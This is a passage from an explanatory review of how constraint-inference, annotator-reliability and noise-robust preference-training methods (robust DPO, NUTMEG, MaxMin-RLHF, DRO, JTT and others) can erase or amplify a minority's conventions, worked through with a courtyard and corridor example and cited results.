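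Under a soft constraint, one person crossing the courtyard no longer rules out a prohibition. Suppose crossing costs 1 and going round costs nothing. The tightest limit on average cost that fits the data is 0.1 if 80 people avoid the courtyard and 0.4 if 20 people do. Gaurav and colleagues fix the limit and learn the costs instead, which only changes the scale. With a limit of 1, a crossing would cost 10 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

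The robot could then cross on up to 10% or 40% of its trips. Neither group follows such a rule, because people in one never cross and people in the other cross whenever they like. For someone who finds crossing disrespectful, a robot that crosses only occasionally still breaks the rule against it. The same average would fit 100 people who each allowed themselves to cross occasionally.

Programs can also express a prohibition as a matter of degree. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a neural network to give each action a feasibility between 0 and 1. If going round has a feasibility of 1 and crossing has a feasibility of φ, the model crosses with probability φ/(1 + φ). The best fit is then φ = 0.11 if 80 people avoid the courtyard and 0.67 if 20 do. These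 numbers again describe the pooled trips, so they don't show that there are two groups.

### A separate set of prohibitions for each group

One solution is to stop looking for a single set of prohibitions. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give the example of trucks and cars, which need to keep different distances from other vehicles. Their method, MMICRL, receives demonstrations without labels and the number of types to look for. It repeats three steps:

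1. It estimates how often each type takes each action in each situation, and assigns every demonstration to the type most likely to have produced it.
2. It infers a separate set of constraints from each type's demonstrations.
3. It trains a policy for each type under those constraints, with an extra term in the objective that keeps the types' behaviour distinct.

MMICRL treats all types as equally common, which helps small groups. Suppose someone avoids the courtyard on both of their recorded trips. A person with the taboo would always avoid it on both trips, and anyone else would do so a quarter of the time. If the types are equally common, the probability that this person has the taboo is 80%. If only a fifth of people had the taboo and the program took this into account, the probability would be 50%. The program also chooses a type before it chooses a demonstration to learn from, so a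 group of 20 people has as much influence on its own inferred prohibitions as a group of 80 has on its own.

The company would still have to join each person's ten trips into one demonstration. Otherwise, the program would assign every trip round the courtyard to the type that never crosses, including the many made by people who sometimes cross. The other type would then contain only crossings, and the program could infer that its members are forbidden to go round. With the trips joined, someone who crosses freely has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being put in the wrong group.

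Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. Each robot came in two types, which had to stay out of opposite areas. The table shows how often each type's learned policies broke that type's true constraint.

| Robot | One set of constraints for both types | Separate constraints (MMICRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
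| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

For the ant, the single set of constraints worked perfectly for one type but failed on two thirds of the other type's runs. MMICRL did better throughout, though its policies still broke the constraints often in two of the four cases. When Qiao and colleagues assigned 20% of the demonstrations to the wrong type in the first round of training, the program recovered, which suggests that it can correct early mistakes about who belongs to which group. The method's design should help small groups, but the main experiments did not vary the groups' relative sizes, so this advantage has not been measured.

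Separate constraints for each group would preserve both the practice and the taboo in the courtyard, but they would also omit a rule that a group ignores and should follow. For example, if some people regularly cross the road at a red light, MMICRL could learn a type with no prohibition against doing so. A robot that imitated that type would also cross at red.

### Shared prohibitions and separate preferences

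*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people share the same hard constraints and differ only in their preferences. This is reasonable for walls and for some safety rules. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) similarly assumes that a kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

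Shah and colleagues' method, MOCI, gives each type k its own preference weights w_k, which measure how much that type likes or dislikes each feature of a route. MOCI estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each type, then uses those probabilities to update the weights and the types' shares of the data. It also searches for shared prohibitions that make the demonstrations more probable, but only among places that nobody visited.

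The courtyard therefore can't become a prohibition as long as one person crosses it. If the company joins each person's trips and asks for two types, MOCI can instead learn that one type strongly dislikes the courtyard and the other doesn't mind it. This works whichever group is larger. It would fail with separate trips, because one type that crosses 40% of the time fits the data exactly as well as two types whose average is 40%.

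Recording a taboo as a dislike makes no difference until circumstances change. Liu and colleagues show in their survey that a prohibition and a penalty can explain the same behaviour but lead to different choices elsewhere. Suppose the program settles on a dislike worth 4.6 units of reward, which gives crossing the courtyard a 1% probability. If building work then made the route round it worse by 6 units, the robot would cross on 80% of its trips. Under a hard constraint it would never cross. The program could distinguish the two explanations only if the recordings included days when going round was difficult.

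Shah and colleagues suggest using MOCI for cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how they weigh survival against quality of life. If a patient refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, MOCI would have to treat the refusal as a strong preference rather than a prohibition, so a large enough medical benefit could outweigh it.

In a test on a small grid, ten demonstrations came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also some harmless squares that neither expert had visited. Its error in recovering the constraints on a five-by-five grid was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of the maximum-likelihood method.

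Little of this improvement seems to come from recognising two types. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on the mixed data, its average error over 50 runs was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two. The errors varied from run to run by far more than this difference. The experts' preferences differed, but both types obeyed the same constraint, so the test didn't include a taboo that only one group followed.

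The designer has to choose the number of types in advance, and Shah and colleagues warn that choosing too few can merge distinct behaviours into one distorted reward. With one type, the 20 people's taboo would become a mild dislike for everyone. MOCI also couldn't infer a real prohibition that a minority ignored. If anyone crossed at a red light, the program could not forbid it.

### What confidence measures

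A designer might hope that a program would assign less confidence to a prohibition when people disagree about it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the designer request a level of confidence. In its driving example, φ is the fraction of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe. Because φ is uncertain, the program learns a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is.

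If the designer asks for 90% confidence, the program sets φ* to the value that the true fraction has a 90% probability of exceeding. With few demonstrations, the curve is wide and φ* is well below the most plausible value, so the program is cautious. The curve narrows and φ* rises as demonstrations are added. The aim is to infer a constraint that is, with the requested confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

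This confidence measures how much data the program has, not how much people agree. Suppose the company could ask people directly whether crossing the courtyard is acceptable, and began by treating every fraction as equally plausible. At 90% confidence, φ* would be as follows.

| People asked | If 20% accept crossing | If 80% accept crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 58% |
| 100 | 16% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 79% |

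If the company let the robot use any route that at least half of people accept, confidence would never affect the result. The robot would avoid the courtyard when 80% of people object and cross it when 20% object. With a stricter threshold of 70%, caution would protect the minority's taboo at first, but the robot would start crossing once the company had asked 100 people. For a minority that wants to cross, caution makes things worse, because it lowers φ* further.

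In the method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, a neural network compares a route with each demonstration and produces fractional counts for and against the route's feasibility. These counts are not a poll of people. If the network learned from pooled trips by the likelihood formula, its estimates could differ from the share of people who accept a route, as the formula's did in the courtyard. The formula gave 0.11 when 20% of people were willing to cross and 0.67 when 80% were.

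With the method set to 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of runs broke the true constraint in four of five simulated robot tasks. Higher confidence reduced violations further but also reduced the reward. In these tasks, the researchers trained the demonstrators on the true constraint and kept only demonstrations that satisfied it, so there was no disagreement to resolve. A designer can also use the method to detect when there are too few demonstrations for the confidence and reward they want. Collecting more from the same population would make the estimate more precise, but 20% of the people would still object to crossing.

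## Annotator reliability and noisy preferences

People also teach programs by judging examples, for instance by labelling a comment as offensive or choosing the better of two answers. These annotators get tired, misread instructions or click at random to finish sooner, so designers use statistical models to decide whose labels to trust. The models usually estimate annotators' reliability from how well their labels agree with other people's, which puts a consistent minority at a disadvantage.

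### Estimating labels and reliability together

Suppose the company films its robot passing people in the corridor and asks the 100 people to label each clip polite or rude. Half the clips show leftward passes. The 80 left-keepers call leftward passes polite and rightward ones rude, and the 20 right-keepers do the opposite. Everyone accidentally gives the label they didn't intend 5% of the time.

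In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together, without an answer key. A typical version works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each clip as a first guess at its true label.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they say "polite" when the true label is polite, and how often when it is rude.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for each clip.
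4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability that a clip's true label is t is proportional to

P(t) × the product over annotators j of P(label from j | t).

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, models annotators more simply. It assumes that on each clip a person either gives the true label or "spams" by choosing a label without regard to the clip. A person's competence is the probability that they are not spamming. Competence is similar to the expertise score for demonstrators and has the same effect on the right-keepers. They contradict the estimated truth 95% of the time, so their competence falls to about 0 and MACE ignores their labels.

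Dawid and Skene's model can go further and treat right-keepers' votes as evidence for the opposite label. Suppose that, by chance, four right-keepers and one left-keeper label a clip of a leftward pass, and the vote is four to one for "rude". The model has learned that right-keepers say "rude" 95% of the time when the true label is polite and 5% of the time when it is rude. Each of their four votes therefore multiplies the odds of "polite" by 19, as does the left-keeper's vote. The model labels the clip polite, with odds of about 2.5 million to one. Under MACE, only the left-keeper's vote affects the result, and the odds of "polite" are 19 to one.

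Reversing votes makes sense for an annotator who has mixed up two buttons, because their labels contain as much information as anyone else's. But the model cannot distinguish that annotator from one who follows a minority convention of keeping right.

A minority usually disagrees with the majority about only some things. For example, everybody in the corridor might call a collision rude. The table shows how Dawid and Skene's model would treat a right-keeper's vote if the disputed clips were spread evenly between the two labels and the estimated truth matched the left-keepers' votes.

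| Clips on which the groups disagree | Right-keepers' apparent accuracy | Effect of their vote on the odds of the label they chose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | × 19 |
| 20% | 77% | × 3.3 |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 80% | 23% | × 0.30 |
| 100% | 5% | × 0.05 |

At 20% disagreement, the right-keepers' votes still count in their favour, but they carry less weight, even on clips that everyone judges the same way. Above 50%, the model starts to reverse their votes.

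### One true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE by giving each clip a separate true label for each group. Their model, also called NUTMEG, describes the labels like this:

- For every clip i and group k there is a true label T_ik. Before seeing the data, the model treats all labels as equally likely.
- Annotator j spams on a given clip with probability 1 − θ_j, where θ_j is their competence.
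- An annotator who isn't spamming gives their own group's true label.
- An annotator who is spamming picks a label according to personal habits ξ_j, such as a tendency to say "polite".

A fitting procedure then finds the competences and habits that make the recorded labels most probable. If the company gives NUTMEG a record of who keeps right, the model can learn that a leftward pass is polite to one group and rude to the other. It then estimates everyone's competence at about 0.9. The remaining tenth of their labels are treated as spam, and half of those match the group's label by chance, which accounts for the observed accuracy of 95%.

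Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated annotators, whose opinions they knew. They created 150 annotators, assigned 80% to a majority and 20% to a minority, and gave each its own spam rate. Five annotators labeled each of 500 items, with two possible labels per item. The researchers varied the share of divisive items, on which the two groups held opposite opinions, from none to all, and the average spam rate from 0 to 25%.

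As the share of divisive items grew, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two other models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels but stayed accurate for the majority. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose to 25%.

NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data. With five annotators per item, about a third of the items would have no minority annotator (0.8⁵ = 33%). NUTMEG can fill these gaps by averaging the minority's estimated labels on other items with the same estimated majority label. If a fifth of all items are divisive, this average will normally match the majority label, so the guess will be wrong for exactly the divisive items. To avoid adding noise, Ivey and colleagues did not fill these gaps when they trained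 models on real data.

NUTMEG's competence estimates also correlated more strongly with the annotators' true competence, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.58 for MACE. Neither model's correlation differed significantly between majority and minority annotators. Ivey and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that older models can underestimate the competence of good annotators. The corridor calculation supports this, but the correlations are weaker evidence, because if MACE rated every minority annotator too low by the same amount, the correlation within that group would not change.

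In a second simulation, 10% of labels were spam and 20% of items were divisive. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for NUTMEG to recover the minority's opinions with 92% accuracy, compared with 80% for copying the majority's true labels. When the minority made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few to reach 92%. Much of this difference is probably due to how many items had no minority annotator. With a 30% minority and five labels per item, 17% of items have none, and with a 10% minority it takes 17 labels per item to get the same percentage. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough annotators from each group instead of just collecting more labels.

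They then used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated how polite or offensive texts were and reported details such as their age, gender, race and education. They ran NUTMEG on the training labels and trained language models to predict each group's ratings. The test ratings came from different annotators. For politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels matched the groups' ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups didn't differ systematically in how they rated offensiveness, since many texts, such as encouragement that contained swearing, were open to individual interpretation. The tests excluded groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so they did not cover the smallest minorities.

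NUTMEG also needs each annotator's group as input. As with quotas in trimming, a grouping unrelated to the convention, such as gender, would not protect the right-keepers. Ivey and colleagues mention clustering annotators by their behaviour as an alternative but do not test it. Even with the right groups, NUTMEG gives a group its own true label whenever its members consistently disagree with everyone else, whether they have a different convention or all received the wrong instructions.

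### Robust training on preferences

Developers of language models often collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Errors in the comparisons can make the language model much worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a 10% increase in reversed preferences can cut a model's win rate, a measure of how often its answers are preferred, by 30%.

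Both approaches usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is an answer's reward. Suppose a visitor asks the company's chatbot which side of the corridor to keep to. Answer A recommends the left, answer B recommends the right, and 80 of the 100 people prefer A. Ordinary training fits p = 0.8, so A's reward is higher by ln 4, or 1.39.

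In 2024 Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced robust DPO, which assumes that each recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with a fixed probability ε. Let ℓ(A) = −ln p be the ordinary loss for a vote for A, and ℓ(B) = −ln(1 − p) the loss for a vote for B. The robust loss for a recorded vote for A is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(A) − εℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε),

and for a vote for B the two letters swap places. If ε is correct, the average robust loss on the recorded votes equals the ordinary loss on the true ones.

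With ε set to 0.2, each vote counts as four thirds of a vote for the recorded answer, minus one third of a vote for the other. The 80 votes for A and 20 for B then add up to exactly 100 for A and none for B. The corrected preference for A is

(0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 1.

The program therefore trains as if all 100 people had chosen A, and it discards the right-keepers' preference as a keying mistake.

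| Assumed flip rate ε | Corrected preference for A | A's advantage in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1.95 |
| 0.15 | 93% | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 100% | Unlimited |

Above 0.2, the formula gives A more than 100% of the votes and B a negative number.

Robust DPO works as intended when ε is the rate of mistaken votes alone. If 80 of 100 people prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 5% of all votes are mistakes, the recorded share for A is 77%. Setting ε to 0.05 corrects this to (0.77 − 0.05)/0.9 = 80%, which removes the errors and preserves the minority's 20%. But the designer has to know the error rate in advance, and anyone who estimates it from how often people disagree will count the minority's real preferences as mistakes.

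A related method, conservative DPO, adds a share ε of the opposite vote instead of subtracting it. With ε at 0.2, the preference for A falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Two designers could therefore agree that a fifth of the votes are wrong, but the one who subtracts would erase the minority's preference, while the one who uses conservative DPO would increase its influence.

### What a noise estimate counts

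Published estimates of noise in preference data vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors, to five datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
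| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is a widely used collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The flagged 38.97% is 125,334 of 321,600 samples. Each sample is probably a single answer rather than a comparison, since Pan and colleagues train their reward model on one answer at a time.

Cleanlab generally flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one, based on patterns it found in the data. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, the model's prediction may be wrong, or the annotator may belong to a group that consistently prefers something else. Telling these apart would require asking the same annotator again or checking whether other members of the group made the same choice.

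The format of the data could also raise the count. In a comparison, the annotator only has to say which answer is better, so both answers can be good or both bad. A program that labels every chosen answer "good" and every rejected one "bad" can therefore create contradictions even when no one has made a mistake. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, which may partly explain their high rates.

Setting the flip rate ε in robust DPO to 0.39 would be risky. The corrected preference would reach 100% whenever at least 61% of people chose the same answer, so any minority of up to 39% would lose all its influence.

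Pan and colleagues instead use their own method, SelectiveRM, which is a more sophisticated form of trimming. It matches the recorded judgements to the reward model's predictions for similar answers, and leaves a chosen share unmatched, which excludes them from training. The excluded judgements are the hardest to match, which they describe as those that contradict the consensus among similar answers. If the company set SelectiveRM to keep 80% of the judgements about the corridor, it would probably leave out the right-keepers'.

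### Where the true preference comes from

Robust DPO uses the same flip rate for every comparison, which is unrealistic because people make more mistakes when two long answers are hard to tell apart. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate rate ε_x for each comparison. In their method, FA-DPO, the probability of the recorded preference is

(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p),

where p is the probability of that preference without flipping. A small model predicts ε_x from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how strongly the language model favours one over the other.

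None of these features identifies the annotator, and all 100 people judged the same two corridor answers, so FA-DPO would give them all the same flip rate. A flip rate of 0 with a true preference of 80% fits their votes perfectly, as do a rate of 0.2 with a true preference of 100% and every suitable combination in between. The votes on this question cannot distinguish between these explanations, though similar comparisons elsewhere in the data may favour one of them.

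FA-DPO can also reverse a vote, much as Dawid and Skene's model does. If the estimated flip rate is above one half and the language model is uncertain, training pushes the model towards the answer that the annotator rejected. Xu and colleagues present this as self-correction, and it helps if distraction or tampering reversed the vote, as they have in mind. But they assume that everyone's preferences come from a single general model of human intention, so they can only account for a settled difference between two groups as flipping.

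*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SymPO, a method that does not estimate a flip rate. It uses a symmetric loss, the kind that RIL-Co uses for demonstrations. One example is the sigmoid loss, which for the corridor votes is 1 − p for a vote for A and p for a vote for B. The average loss is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest when p is 1. With 51 votes for A and 49 for B, the average would be 0.51 − 0.02p, which is also lowest when p is 1.

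This is harmless if the aim is only to rank the answers correctly, and Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough to improve the language model. But their proof assumes that the true reward is higher for whichever answer people prefer more than half the time. By that definition, A is truly better if it gets 51 votes. Their example of noise is an annotator who always favours one company's newer language model over its older one, regardless of quality. A right-keeper's choices are also consistent.

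Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, cite earlier work for the point that recorded preferences alone generally cannot reveal the flip rates, so they add a small set of trusted judgements. In CleanRM, each answer is truly liked or disliked, and two rates describe how often people record a dislike for a liked answer (μ) and a like for a disliked one (ν). The program estimates both rates for each answer, and turns a recorded judgement r (1 for a like, 0 for a dislike) into the corrected value

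(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

It adjusts the rates until the corrected judgements resemble the trusted ones for similar answers.

The true preference is then whatever the trusted judgements contain. If they came from experts who all keep left, CleanRM would treat the right-keepers' judgements as errors. If they came from a random sample of the 100 people, the trusted set would have the same 80–20 split as the rest, and the program could keep that split without correction. Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or repeated annotation as sources of trusted judgements. Repeated annotation would protect the right-keepers only if the company kept all the answers instead of taking a majority vote.

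An example from Pan and colleagues shows how easily a difference in values can count as noise under the definition. They compare two replies to someone in difficulty, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They say that neither quality is always more important, but then suppose that the true preference is for practical help and describe the choices of people who value emotional support as deviations from it.

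CleanRM works well against artificial noise. The researchers treated the original labels in three datasets as correct, flipped some of them, and kept 5% as the trusted set. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On HelpSteer, R² rose from −0.187 with ordinary training to 0.343, while the best competing method reached 0.291. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it rose from 0.652 to 0.803. The flips depended on the answers rather than on the people judging them, so these results don't show how CleanRM would treat a group that consistently disagreed.

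### Training for the least satisfied group

A different approach gives each group its own reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in MaxMin-RLHF (2024), which trains the language model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over groups u of (average reward of π for group u),

with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

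Suppose each group in the corridor gives a reward of 1 to the answer that recommends its own side and 0 to the other. A chatbot that maximised the average reward would always recommend the left, for an average of 0.8. If we ignore the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF would recommend each side half the time, because any other mixture would leave one group with less than 0.5. Now suppose there is a third answer, "watch which way the other person is going", to which both groups give 0.7. Maximising the average would still favour the left, but MaxMin-RLHF would switch to the third answer, whatever the sizes of the groups.

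A group's share of the data affects how well the program can learn that group's reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that MaxMin-RLHF learns a small group's preferences from that group's data alone. They repeated one of its experiments and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results approached the majority's. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons, then uses each group's data to learn how much weight that group gives to each trait. Left-keepers and right-keepers could thus both help the program recognise a clear answer, but it would still have to learn from the right-keepers' votes which side they prefer.

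Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with simulated groups. In one task, a language model completed film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also liked them short. In the other, a model solved school maths problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score for the results. If the true rewards had been known, this score would have been 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

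| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. In the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the groups' tastes in style differed so much that learning them together hurt performance. Which method is better therefore depends on how much data the minority supplies and how similar its preferences are to the majority's.

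Both methods require group membership to be known or inferred. They also protect any group they are given. If one group of annotators had misunderstood the task, MaxMin-RLHF would optimize for their preferences just as strongly.

### Keeping the pairs that a global model gets wrong

Trimming drops the examples that a model fits worst. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite for people in countries whose preferences are poorly represented. Its method, SCPO, starts from a global reward model trained on broad preference data. It goes through the comparisons from one country, such as Chile, and keeps those where the global model gives the annotator's chosen answer a probability below a threshold τ. With τ at 0.5, it keeps exactly the pairs that the global model ranks differently from the annotator. The aim is to train on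 preferences distinctive to the country instead of those the global model already predicts.

A second step then reduces the weight of the strongest disagreements. If the global model gives the annotator's choice a probability q below one half, the weight in the basic setting is q/(1 − q). Suppose the global model has learned from the corridor votes that 80% of people prefer the advice to keep left. A right-keeper's vote then has a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If 95% preferred the left, the weight would be 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that the more strongly a choice contradicts the global consensus, the more likely it is to be an error. Robust methods make the same inference, so SCPO selects the votes that distinguish the minority but gives the least weight to those that differ most from the consensus.

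Oh and colleagues trained reward models for seven countries on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The table shows how often the models predicted annotators' choices correctly, averaged over the countries. The last column covers only the pairs on which the annotators disagreed with the global model.

| Training method | All pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's data, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
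| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone made the models good at predicting the disputed pairs but worse than chance overall, presumably because they no longer had examples of the many preferences the country shares with others. Adding the weights fixed this, and the untuned combination was slightly better than ordinary training overall and much better on the disputed pairs. The tuned version used a threshold of 0.7, which kept some pairs on which the global model mildly agreed. It had the highest overall accuracy but was barely better than ordinary training at predicting the country's distinctive preferences.

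Oh and colleagues warn that a very high score on disputed pairs may indicate a biased model, because some of those pairs contain errors or extreme views. This concern is reasonable, but it means neither column can show whether a model has learned a country's conventions, since nobody has established which of the disputed choices the annotators would stand by.

The benefit also depended on the global model. With a larger one, Tülu 3, the untuned combination scored 61.4% overall, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. On a separate set of survey questions, SCPO raised the similarity between the reward model's scores and people's answers from 83.0% to 89.7%, averaged over four countries. The researchers left out two other countries where ordinary training beat SCPO.

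SCPO treats each country as a single group, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge can hide minorities within a country. If most Chileans in the data kept left and a few kept right, all their votes would go into one Chilean reward model, and those who kept right would again be a minority.

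## Discarding or amplifying hard examples

SCPO's filter is one of a family of methods that give more weight to examples with a high loss. A model that fits some people badly may have learned too little from their group, and giving their examples more weight could correct this. Trimming discards these high-loss examples instead. Adding weight can help a model learn a minority convention, but it can also amplify mistakes, because both tend to have a high loss.

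### Training on the worst-off fraction

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares a model for the worst case among a range of possible populations, instead of for the average of the recorded one. In a common version, the designer picks a fraction α, and the program looks for the model settings θ that achieve

min over θ of (1/(αN)) Σ ℓ_θ(s), summed over the αN examples s with the highest loss,

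where N is the number of examples. In words, it minimises the average loss of the fraction α of the data that the model fits worst. Trimming minimises the total of the lowest losses instead.

No group that supplies at least a fraction α of the data can have a higher average loss than this worst fraction. Lowering the worst fraction's loss therefore limits the loss of every such group, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. The designer only needs to know the size of the smallest group to protect. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate this size without learning anyone's group. Each person is asked whether they keep right and tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and let the second toss decide the answer. If a share β of people say yes, the true share is about 2β − ½. In the corridor, 35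 of the 100 people would say yes on average, which gives the correct 20%.

Suppose the company sets α to 0.2 and trains one policy for everybody. As long as the policy favours the left, the worst-fitting fifth of the passes are all rightward, so the program keeps shifting the policy to the right until both sides are equally likely. The minority gains influence, but the robot now chooses its side at random, so the right-keepers' average loss falls from 1.41 to 0.69 and the left-keepers' rises from 0.32 to 0.69.

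If visitors wore badges, the model could tell the groups apart, and ordinary training would learn both conventions. DRO would learn them less well. In every 100 passes, people slip and take their group's unusual side five times. These slips now have the highest loss, so all five are among the worst 20 passes. The policy that best fits those 20 passes takes the unusual side 25% of the time instead of 5%.

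In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found a similar sensitivity to bad data in the COMPAS records. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy swung up and down during training. They then removed the 1,000 highest-loss records, out of 5,049, over five rounds, and DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made DRO unstable again but hardly affected ordinary training. The cleaning step was itself a form of trimming, so it may also have removed correct records that were hard to fit.

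### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler way to emphasise hard examples. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the examples that it misclassifies, called the error set E.
2. Train a second model on all the data, counting each example in E λ times.

The second model therefore minimises

λ Σ ℓ_θ(s) over the examples in E + Σ ℓ_θ(s) over all the others.

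Stopping the first model early matters, because a model that trained for longer might fit everything and leave the error set empty.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on data with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. A model that relies on the background will misclassify the few waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss.

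| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Online comments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

DRO helped less than JTT, apparently because it keeps recalculating which examples are worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, images of waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's error set, but only between 1% and 10% of the examples that DRO emphasised at any time. When Liu and colleagues recalculated JTT's error set every ten rounds of training, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

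In the corridor, a large weight λ replaces the majority's convention with the minority's. With one policy for everybody, the first model predicts that every pass will go left, so the error set contains all 23 rightward passes in every 100. Nineteen of them follow the right-keepers' convention and four are left-keepers' slips. The second model goes left with probability 77/(77 + 23λ), which is 50% if λ is about 3.3, 25% if λ is 10 and 3% if λ is 100.

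Badges would not remove the problem. If the first model stops training before it learns what they mean, the error set is the same as it was without them. With λ at 19, the left-keepers' four slips carry as much total weight as their 76 intended passes, so the second model gives left and right equal probability for anyone without a badge.

The designer can choose a better λ by testing the model on a validation set with known groups. Liu and colleagues found this essential. When they chose the settings for average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, below that of ordinary training. But the set can be small, and on Waterbirds 119 labelled examples were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. The designer therefore doesn't need to identify every right-keeper, but somebody must already suspect that the group exists.

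It is still common to train a first model and then emphasise the examples it gets wrong. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes this as the usual strategy when group labels are missing, and improves it by making the first model more dependent on shortcuts. *ProME* (2026) describes a more recent method that builds groups from the inputs and class labels. The method has to take the class labels as given at that stage, so false labels could still affect the groups.

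### Poisoned examples and small groups

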